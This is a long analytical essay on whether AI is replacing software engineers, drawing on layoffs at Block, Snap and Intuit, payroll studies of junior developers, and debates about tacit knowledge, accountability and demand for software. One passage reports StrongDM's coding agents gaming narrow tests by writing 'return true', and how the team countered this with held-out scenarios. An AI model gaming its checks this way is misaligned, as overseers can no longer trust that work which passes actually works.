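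An engineer who remembers the original problem would reject the change in seconds, but a filter can't, because the code doesn't include the reason for the limit. A comment beside the limit or a test of the program under heavy load would have made the mistake detectable, but these safeguards only protect decisions that somebody thought to record. FrontierCode can catch a warning split between two channels because a maintainer listed that fault as a blocker in the rubric for that one task. Nobody writes such a rubric for an ordinary pull request.

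Lamb still often finds AI-written code that works as intended but wasn't needed, fixes the wrong problem, or hides a symptom without fixing its cause. He adds that people often write such code too. In one case, different contributors sent DataFusion a series of patches to its handling of subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for one new kind of query and led to several new bugs that gave users wrong results. A reviewer who saw only one patch would have had little reason to object. The maintainers noticed the pattern, stopped the patches, and began work on a design that covers the general case.

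Lamb now often asks authors to explain their changes in their own words before he merges them. In one pull request full of long generated comments, this cut the added code from 1,526 lines to 1,164. Docusaurus, a website builder, requires contributors to discuss any significant change with the team before they submit it. This takes a maintainer a few minutes of reading and can stop a wrong design before anyone has written the code, but only six of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied call for approval in advance.

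## Have employers replaced software engineers with AI?

Somebody still has to judge whether a code change is wanted, but a company may decide that it needs far fewer engineers to do so. In 2026 several technology companies cut large parts of their staff, and the companies or the press linked the cuts to AI. Layoffs are only part of the evidence, because a company can also replace engineers with AI by not hiring new ones.

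### Block's 4,000 jobs

On 26 February 2026 Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day.

Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, defended this explanation in an interview with Fortune (Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). She said that output per engineer had risen 40% since September, and that a team had used AI tools to build a risk model in a fraction of the usual three months. If engineers did produce 40% more, Block could have kept its output steady with about 71% of them (1/1.4). That would justify cutting 29% of engineers, but the 40% figure doesn't cover other staff,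 and Block planned to grow.

Ahuja told people who suspected ordinary over-hiring to "look at the data". Block made about $500,000 in gross profit per employee in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and it aimed for about $2 million in 2026. But the projected rise to $2 million comes mostly from the layoffs. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18%, and with 40% fewer employees, profit per employee would nearly double (1.18 / 0.6 = 1.97) whatever the reason for the cuts. Little of the rise to $750,000 came from Goose, Block's own AI agent, either, because the company started using it only about 18 months before March 2026.

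Block had other reasons to cut staff. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that it had been restructuring since 2024, with a lagging share price and repeated job cuts. Dorsey admitted that Block had overhired during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, though he said he had corrected this in mid-2024. DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* (2026) notes that Block had never before blamed AI for job cuts.

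In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) call Block's explanation "AI washing", or presenting ordinary cost-cutting as the result of AI. They note that Block's workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic. They also cite Naoko Takeda, a Cash App data scientist who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and quit despite being offered a 75% raise to stay, but one employee's view is weak evidence about a whole company. They say Block was under massive financial pressure, but its gross profit had just risen 24% in a year, so the pressure seems to have come mainly from the share price. Still, their main point, that Block had grown too large before AI could do much of the work, is well supported.

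It is unclear how many of the 4,000 were engineers. Fortune (2026) reported that people who worked on AI also lost their jobs, including a woman who had joined Block to build AI only weeks earlier. Ahuja expected Block to keep hiring for sales and AI-focused engineering jobs.

Block has done well since. In August Dorsey said that it was releasing products faster than before (Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Gross profit in the third quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier, though 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes most of that quarter's strength to Cash App's loans. Block evidently manages without the people it dismissed, but this could be because AI took over their work or because the company never needed them. Dorsey's account has since moved towards the second explanation. According to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos*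 (2026), a Spanish report from 5 December, he now explains the cuts by a chain of command that slowed the flow of information.

### Snap and Intuit

Snap, which makes Snapchat, announced in April that it would lay off about 1,000 people, or 16% of its full-time staff, and close more than 300 unfilled jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor say that its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason, but his memo to staff doesn't quite support this (Spiegel 2026, *Organizational Changes at Snap*). He first describes the need for profitable growth and a saving of more than $500 million a year, and later mentions AI as a reason to think the remaining teams could do the work.

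Money also explains Snap's layoffs better than AI does. An activist investor, Irenic Capital Management, had publicly recommended cutting about 1,000 jobs, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor add that about 150 of the jobs cut, in a variety of roles, were in the augmented reality division. If AI had been replacing programmers, one would expect the cuts to fall on programmers across the company rather than heavily on one product.

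Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks, cut about 3,000 of its 18,200 staff in May. Much of the press connected the cuts with AI, but the chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, told analysts that "none of it had to do with AI", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He said Intuit was removing layers of management, jobs that mainly involved coordinating others, and duplicate functions, according to Traders Union's *Intuit says workforce cut aimed to streamline operations, not AI-driven replacement*.

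AI could still have contributed. Intuit said the cuts would free resources for its AI products, and its shares had fallen about 41% since January as investors worried that AI would disrupt tax and accounting software. In its previous big round of layoffs, in 2024, Intuit cut 1,800 people while also shifting towards AI, and said it wasn't trying to save money (Estrada (2024), in *Intuit is laying off 1,800 employees*).

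Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January, and DL News reports that its finance chief linked the cuts to reducing costs while the company spent more on AI. An engineer laid off to help pay for data centres has lost her job because of AI, even though no AI does her work. This may be common. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, describes technology firms reorganising their staff to justify that spending.

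Technology companies had laid off more than 111,000 people in 2026 by the time Intuit announced its cuts, according to figures from the tracking site Layoffs.fyi in eWeek's *Intuit Cuts 3,000 Jobs, Putting Spotlight on Tech’s AI Restructuring Wave* (2026). That total covers all occupations and causes, so it doesn't show how many engineers AI has replaced.

### What employers tell officials and surveys

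Large employers in the United States must file a notice before a mass layoff. In March 2025 New York became the first state to add a box to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. Narayanan and Kapoor asked the state's labour department again in late May 2026 and learned that one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked it. Its notice covered 46 workers out of about 25,000, or 0.2%.

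Companies may leave the box unticked to avoid bad publicity or awkward questions about which jobs AI now does, so 0.2% is probably too low. The notices also leave out unfilled jobs, like the 300 that Snap closed. But 0.2% is strikingly small compared with what companies tell investors, who rewarded Block and Snap with higher share prices.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide. Only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI already in use, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of what AI would do. Another 39% had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation.

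They treat this gap as evidence of AI washing. But if the executives answered honestly, three in five had already cut staff because of what they expected from AI. Those cuts show that AI affects employment before it can do the work, but they are not evidence that it can. The survey covered executives in general, so the share for software teams could be quite different.

Cutting jobs in anticipation of AI can also be a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that companies may have to rehire, and give the Swedish payments company Klarna as an example. Klarna had boasted about how much customer-service work its AI assistant did, but in 2025 it began recruiting people again. Those were customer-service jobs, though, and none of the three companies above has announced that it is rehiring the engineers it let go.

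### Fewer jobs for workers in their early twenties

If AI mostly reduces hiring, payroll records should be more informative than layoff announcements. The best-known study of these records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which uses data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any given month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by a language model, and compares employment in these groups for workers of different ages. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

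Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. That put young workers' employment in the exposed groups 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations grew about 4%, compared with 6% for all occupations.

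In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is updated monthly, showed large declines in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older ones. Employment in the youngest group had already fallen by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to the first version of the underlying study, as quoted by Sivan in a newsletter.

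The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers, not from dismissals. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the exposed occupations as in the others.

### How slower hiring shrinks a team

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reached a similar result by comparing firms instead of occupations. They used résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for people to integrate the technology into its work, and compared junior employment at adopters and other firms before and after adoption. They also compared junior with senior employees inside the same firms, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally.

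Junior employment at adopters fell relative to the other firms by 7.7% in the first comparison and 12% in the second, according to Empirical Economics of AI, a site that summarises research and warns that its summaries may contain errors. The main cause was a 22% drop in junior hiring. Senior employment hardly changed.

A 22% drop in hiring is enough to produce a decline of this size without layoffs. Suppose a company has 100 junior engineers, 30% of them leave or are promoted each year, and it hires 30 new ones a year. If it cuts hiring by 22%, to 23.4 a year, it will have about 93 juniors after one year and 89 after two. Layoff notices wouldn't show the decline, and the people it would otherwise have hired wouldn't know it.

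Evidence from Sweden, where the law restricts dismissals, supports the same conclusion. According to ProMarket, Swedish employers with high exposure to AI have been slow to replace juniors who leave, but do not seem to be laying off juniors in large numbers.

The decline in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger found began in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and coding agents were not in general use. Few firms could have replaced a junior engineer with AI by then. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but the firms that were quick to advertise for AI specialists could also have been the ones that hired too many juniors during the pandemic. Comparing juniors with seniors doesn't rule out this explanation, because a firm that has over-hired usually cuts back on new recruits first.

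With the fullest set of controls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline in jobs exposed to AI became statistically significant only in 2024. That timing fits AI better, and according to Stanford's dashboard, the earlier declines had mostly other causes. Developer employment was weak before coding agents could have affected it. In January 2024 the United States had fewer software developers than six years earlier, according to ADP Research.

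### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

Other things also changed in the technology industry around the time ChatGPT was released. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive to pay engineers now for products that would earn money later. Firms that had expanded during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by adding controls to a comparison of the occupations most and least exposed to AI, using data from firms with records since 2018.

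| Control added | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed against least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. The measure of exposure to them comes from the years before 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods, so it could miss some of the effect on software firms. The gap also kept widening for years after rates peaked, which is more persuasive evidence against rates as the explanation.

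The pandemic boom explains part of the decline. Employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed jobs, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall erased the boom, which was over by November 2022, and left relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

Of the three controls, education matters most. Adding it halves the estimate, and with all three the result is no longer statistically significant. If AI is good at exactly what universities teach, then controlling for degrees removes part of the effect of AI, and −17.9 is the better figure. If graduates had a hard time for other reasons, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

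A change to American tax law may also have reduced hiring. From 2022, firms could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. A start-up that earned $1 million and paid all of it to developers owed tax despite making no profit. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States. The dashboard still showed large declines among young developers a year later, though firms may be slow to start hiring again.

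Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the tax explanation by excluding computer occupations, and then technology firms, and they find nearly the same gap among the remaining workers. This is good evidence that something is holding back young workers well beyond the technology industry, and AI is an obvious candidate. But the test provides no evidence about developers, because it excludes them. The tax rule and the end of the hiring boom could have reduced young developers' employment in addition to any effect of AI.

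Offshoring is hard to rule out for the same reason. The gap also appears in occupations that people can't do remotely, which companies can't easily move abroad. But developers can work from anywhere, and a job moved abroad looks the same in American payroll records as one lost to AI.

The gap may also be larger in ADP's records than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in ADP's data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and a gap that small could be due to chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Much of the software industry belongs to this group, so ADP's figures are probably a better guide to software than to the rest of the economy.

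### The best case that AI has reduced hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' strongest evidence for AI's role comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on requests to Claude, sorted into those that hand a task over and those in which the person works on it with Claude. Employment of young workers was lower in occupations where more requests handed the task over, by about 10% for each standard deviation. Where people mostly worked with Claude, there was no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

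Employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI also fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This is consistent with AI reducing employment, but those states may also have had a larger technology hiring boom that later reversed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

Chen and Stratton's finding that gains in coding only partly carry over into employment is compatible with the payroll data, because workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If a fifth of those jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by about 1.5%, which is easy to miss in a firm's headcount.

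### Prospects for junior developers

There is little sign that weaker demand for juniors has also lowered their pay. Young workers' starting pay was not clearly linked to exposure to AI. Young developers' base pay even rose faster than older developers' for a while after 2022, possibly because firms mainly stopped hiring lower-paid young developers. Graduates who find a job are therefore not much worse off in salary, but getting one is harder.

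One explanation is that AI is better at what a junior has learned from books than at what a senior has learned at work. A new graduate knows the rules of a programming language and the standard ways of sorting a list, which are in the models' training data. A senior engineer may also know things that nobody wrote down, such as that large exports slow the accounting program for everyone else. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, though this link disappears after controlling for education.

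Firms also seem to be asking for different skills. *Business Insider* followed software engineers through May and June 2026 and found that employers had begun testing how well applicants work with AI, according to The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026). Senior engineers benefited most from the tools because they could recognise wrong answers. Juniors used to learn to do this by fixing bugs and building simple features, which are now the easiest tasks to give to an agent.

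A single company loses little by hiring fewer juniors, since it can recruit experienced engineers from elsewhere, but the whole industry can't do that. If every senior engineer starts as a junior, a permanent 22% cut in junior hiring will eventually leave about 22% fewer senior engineers, unless more juniors stay in the profession. The shortage would take about a decade to appear, and how much it mattered would depend on whether AI could do senior engineers' work by then.

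## Is there a part of the job that better models will not take over?

Whether AI will be able to do senior engineers' work depends largely on how quickly models improve. But some people argue that humans will keep part of the job no matter how good models get, while others expect agents to do all of it eventually.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers. Deciding means working out what the problem is and specifying what to build. Executing means designing and coding it. Delivering includes testing, integration and maintenance, and answering for the result. All three require a deep understanding of the code and the business. Their argument is roughly this:

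1. AI has already compressed most of the executing layer.
2. Better models alone will not automate deciding and delivering.
3. Those two layers limit how much software a team can deliver.
4. Therefore better models will not replace software engineers.

Their best evidence for the third premise is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub. Agents led to an eightfold rise in lines of code but only 30% more releases. If lines of code are a fair measure of how much faster coding became, Amdahl's law gives s, the share of the work that was coding before:

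1 / (1 − s + s/8) = 1.3

So s is about 26%, and even instant coding would have raised releases by only 36%. The estimate is rough because agents write wordier code and many projects release new versions on a fixed schedule.

The second premise is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor say that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can delegate it too, so people move on to harder decisions. Even if there will always be harder decisions, it doesn't follow that people would make them better than AI. They also think that law and professional norms can keep people accountable for software even if AI becomes reliable. That is partly a proposal, and competition could undermine it.

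*We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) accepts only half of the second premise. It predicts that agents will take over reviewing, maintaining and running software, because none of that work is beyond them in principle. Deciding what to build and what counts as good would stay with people longest. If the number of releases began to rise almost as fast as the number of lines of code, without more failures, that would be good evidence that the delivering layer is shrinking too.

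### Difficulty in the problem itself

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, made an older version of this argument in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He called some of the difficulty of software accidental, because it comes from the tools of the day, such as clumsy programming languages. The rest is essential, because specifying exactly what a program should do is hard in any language. Better tools remove only accidental difficulty, and removing all of it would speed up the work tenfold only if it took up at least nine tenths of the effort. Brooks therefore concluded that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

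*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) applies the distinction to agents. They may do much of the implementation, but people still have to decide what a system should do and what evidence is enough to accept it. In the export-button story, writing code faster doesn't help the team decide whether big exports should be allowed to slow the program for everyone else.

The best reply is that Brooks was writing about tools that help a person carry out a decision. An agent that reads the customers' complaints, proposes three designs and builds all of them is working on the essential part too. Brooks recommended quick prototypes because customers rarely know what they want until they have tried something, and agents have made prototypes very easy to build.

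A tenfold gain over a whole project, from the first request to a working product, would count against Brooks, and OpenAI has reported something close to it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three OpenAI engineers, later seven, built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Agents produced about a million lines, and hundreds of OpenAI's staff have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

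If he is right, either nine tenths of the usual effort was accidental or the agents did some of the essential work. But nobody built the product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI sells the agent that the team used. The users were also mostly colleagues, and it is much easier to find out what colleagues want than what paying customers want.

### Understanding that nobody wrote down

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to extend it, rather than the code itself. He called this understanding a theory and thought no document could fully express it.

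In his main example, a second team set out to extend a compiler. It had the code, full documentation and advice from the original team, but it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. Years later, after other people had maintained the compiler without the original team's guidance, additions had made that design useless.

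One could argue from Naur that some of the work will stay with humans, because changing a program well requires a theory of it, nobody can write the whole theory down, and an agent has only what somebody wrote down. The last premise is doubtful, because an agent can also run the program thousands of times and read every change in its history, and it may form a working theory that way. The argument would look much weaker if agents took over a large program whose developers had all left and extended it for several years without damaging its design.

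Some of the missing knowledge is about the organisation. *"Coding is solved" misses the point* (Mastykarz, 2026) lists questions an engineer in a mature company must answer before adding a button, such as which team owns that part of the program and why nobody has added the button already. If agents can't get this unwritten knowledge, they will still need the experienced staff who have it.

Companies can write much of it down, though. Lopopolo's team moved decisions out of chat threads and into the repository, because agents can use only the information they have access to. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo et al., 2026) describes a longer effort to turn experience into rules. Over 12 weeks, a software engineering professor used agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. It had 420,000 lines of production code. When the agents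 kept making the same kind of mistake, he added an automatic check or changed the design to prevent it.

This suggests that a lot of tacit knowledge has simply not been written down. But the professor had 16 years of professional experience, and he had to recognise what a failure meant before he could write a rule against it. The study also covers only one project, and he helped to analyse it. *Harness Engineering*, on the site of the software author Martin Fowler, warns that such rules "can only go so far". *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) proposes that agents should call a person wherever knowledge is hard to write down. Counting those calls would be a good test. If they fell towards zero in a long-lived project while the business kept changing, tacit knowledge would be a temporary obstacle.

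### Who answers for a failure?

Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that engineers who understand the code must remain, at least where mistakes can do serious harm. In fields such as health care, finance and aviation, somebody must be accountable for mistakes that lose money or kill people. It has to be a person, because an AI can't pay a fine or go to prison, and nobody can be accountable for a system they don't understand. Ewerlöf accepts that people needn't read the code of prototypes or of small programs for their own use.

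The weak premise is that someone must understand the code to be accountable for it. Chief executives already answer for software they couldn't read, and companies pay for failures through contracts, insurance and the courts. A law could make a company liable for its software whether or not any employee had read it. Accountability also doesn't require many people, since one engineer could take responsibility for the work of fifty agents.

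StrongDM, a security software company, has already tried to do without this kind of understanding. One of its teams has rules that forbid people to write or review code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. No standard defines how well such software must score in tests, insurers have no category for it, and vendors still use the disclaimers they wrote for human-made software. These are serious obstacles today, but institutions could remove them. The accountability argument would fail if hospitals and banks bought unreviewed software and insurers covered it at ordinary prices.

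### Software that no person writes or reads

Cao (2026) makes a general case for replacement in *The End of Software Engineering*. The number of ways a program's parts can interact grows exponentially with the number of parts. People's ability to reason about these interactions is fixed, while models' ability grows with computing power, so Cao predicts that agents will handle systems that people can't. Cao also expects agents to write code when they need it and throw it away afterwards, so that customers will buy results instead of programs.

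Cao's mathematics doesn't support this. He says the number of interactions grows like 2ⁿ for n parts, but his derivation gives 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2. For ten parts, the first formula gives 1,024 and the second about 35 trillion. Even if the number grew like 2ⁿ, doubling a model's capacity would let it handle only one more part. People manage large programs by dividing them so that most parts never interact, and agents will have to do the same. Cao also concedes that fully autonomous development is several years off. He cites a benchmark, EvoClaw, on which agents scored over 80% on separate tasks but at most 38% when they had to keep changing the same program.

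The stronger case comes from teams that already work this way. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains how StrongDM's team replaced code review. At first its agents cheated on narrow tests, for instance by writing `return true`. The team then wrote scenarios of how customers would use the software and often kept them outside the code, where the agents couldn't rewrite them. An AI judge estimates what share of the runs through these scenarios would satisfy the user. The team also had agents build working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour.

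This approach is a serious answer to the claim that people must read code. It is weaker evidence that software needs no engineers, because the team still designs the scenarios. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's engineers still set priorities, turn users' feedback into requirements and check the results. The AI judge may also overlook the same faults as the agents that wrote the code. It would count against the approach if customers reported many failures in software that had scored well on its scenarios.

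Those who expect full replacement can add that agents keep taking on longer tasks. If the longest task is now about 40 hours and the length doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach a year of human work, about 1,800 hours, in 5.5 doublings, or around July 2028. The argument also assumes that an engineer's job is one long task of the kind METR measures. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, whereas a year at an accounting-software company partly involves deciding which tasks to do. The assumption would be false if task lengths kept doubling and companies still needed as many people to direct the agents for each product.

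### Can agents find out what to build?

Perhaps agents could decide what to build by finding out what customers want. Engineers do this by talking to customers, showing them early versions and watching what they do, and an agent can do the same with every customer at once, in any language. Cao expects "product manager" agents to turn a business's wishes into specifications. Paxton also expects AI to write more and more of the design documents, though he thinks agents still struggle with taste, or knowing what is good.

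The best reply is that the answers often don't exist until somebody makes a choice. The professor in Davis and colleagues' study started with a tool for PowerPoint files, and coworkers asked for PDF support after seeing it. An agent could have handled that request, but it is harder when customers disagree. If some accountants want large exports immediately and others want the program to stay fast, someone has to decide which to prioritize. Davis and colleagues also note that agents given an incomplete request may infer requirements that nobody intended.

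But an agent could be told to maximise the company's profit and left to choose the product's features as well. Owners would still have to set the goal, but they needn't be engineers. The best evidence against this argument would be a fair trial in which agents chose the features of several products for a year and those products lost customers to similar ones run by people. *We are all Product Engineers now* says its writer hasn't seen anyone use an agent for this work, so there is little evidence either way.

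### Does code still have to be readable?

Maintainability matters because changing a program is expensive. If agents can rewrite a program for a few hundred dollars, as one did with gotree, a team could replace bad code instead of improving it.

However, a rewrite needs a complete account of what the old program does, and the old program is often the only one. The best copies of gotree failed one test in 2,001. If a monthly rewrite broke one behaviour in 2,000, a program with 20,000 behaviours that customers rely on would lose ten of them a month. Tests could catch those losses, but the team would have to maintain a very thorough set. If firms that regularly rewrote large programs had more failures than firms that repaired theirs, that would be strong evidence against relying on rewrites.

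A related argument is that code needs to be clear only to whoever changes it, so people needn't be able to read it if agents make all the changes. Lopopolo's team works this way, organising its code for agents first and accepting a style that people may dislike.

The team's experience also shows that agents need well-structured code. The agents copied whatever patterns they found, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Now agents do most of the cleaning, following rules that the engineers wrote. Messy code slows agents as well as people, so code meant only for agents to read may still be fairly readable to people.

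*Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026) warns of "comprehension debt", the growing gap between how much code exists and how much any person understands. It reports that Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran a fully automated system for about four months without anybody reading the code, and that finding the eventual fault took painstaking work by hand. This is a single second-hand case, and models have improved since. But if agents can't repair a fault, a company where nobody understands the code is in serious trouble. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how well such a system holds together over years. If these systems usually needed people to fix them after a year or two, the argument that AI can replace engineers would fail.

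### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work closing?

Most of these disputes depend on whether agents are getting better at work that no test can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It is difficult to train models for open-ended work such as designing good architecture, which is hard to reward because its benefits may take years to appear.

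The main evidence for the chasm is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers firmly rejected both results.

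AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They stopped with more than half of their AI model budget unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress, and acknowledge this. Research is also more open-ended than most software work. A team that makes accounting software can look at competitors' products, while a researcher is trying to find something that nobody knows.

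The best reply comes from *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, which tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper in which two AI players try to convince a judge about a handwritten digit. The number of requirements met, out of 14, rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, although the ability seemed to appear suddenly because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. Models may likewise be improving at open-ended work without yet producing anything an expert would accept.

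That shows how progress can stay hidden, but the experiment's task had a right answer from the start, so someone could list 14 requirements for it. Two good engineers might disagree on such a list for what a company should build next.

The gap can also grow while agents improve at both kinds of task. If agents went from 30% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 25% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 25 points to 65 even though their open-ended score rose fivefold. The steady rise in scores on maintainers' rubrics suggests that agents are improving at work that needs some judgement. But it is unknown whether the gap is closing, because nobody has given the same open-ended test to several generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly. If experts began accepting the agents' papers within a year or so, "growing chasm" would be the wrong description.

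### Would cheaper software mean more engineers?

Even if people keep part of the job, there may be work for many more engineers or far fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for engineers to hold up and perhaps grow. They reason that AI makes software cheaper, that people buy much more software when it is cheaper, and that AI can't replace the engineers who make it. They contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so much.

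Suppose 1,000 engineers make 1,000 programs a year, which sell for $100,000 each. AI then doubles what each engineer can make. If the price covers nothing but engineers' pay and competition passes on the whole saving, the price falls to $50,000. If pay is only 60% of the price and the other costs stay the same, it falls to $70,000. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity e, in this simple model:

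programs sold = 1,000 × (old price / new price)^e

The number of engineers needed is half the number of programs sold.

| Elasticity | Engineers needed if the price falls to $50,000 | Engineers needed if the price falls to $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 707 | 598 |
| 1.5 | 1,414 | 854 |
| 2.5 | 2,828 | 1,220 |

Employment rises only if sales more than double. Any elasticity above 1 is enough when the whole saving reaches customers, but it has to be above about 1.9 when engineers' pay is 60% of the price. Economists call demand elastic whenever the figure is above 1, so engineers could lose jobs even if demand for software is elastic. Narayanan and Kapoor call demand for software highly elastic but give no figure.

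*We are all Product Engineers now* goes further and assumes that the need for software has no practical limit. It cites the terrible websites of dentists and schools, and argues that developers would otherwise not be so well paid. The websites are good evidence, but high pay is not, because it shows that engineers are scarce at today's prices, not how much more software people would buy if it cost half as much.

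Consumer software may already be near a limit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* looked in part at mobile apps and found that people didn't use the resulting apps any more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor think business software has much more room to grow, because companies can still automate a lot of work that people do by hand.

The new work might also go to people who aren't software engineers. A lawyer may be able to build her own legal software by describing what she needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. They say that people made similar predictions about FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and that the hard part is judgement rather than syntax. But those languages still required users to write code, which weakens the comparison.

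The simplest test of the demand argument is total spending. If the price of custom software fell and companies also spent less on it, elasticity would be below 1 and employment would fall in either column. Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor find that software engineers' employment is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Growth in demand has therefore not yet made up for the work AI has taken over, though companies may need years to think of uses for cheaper software.
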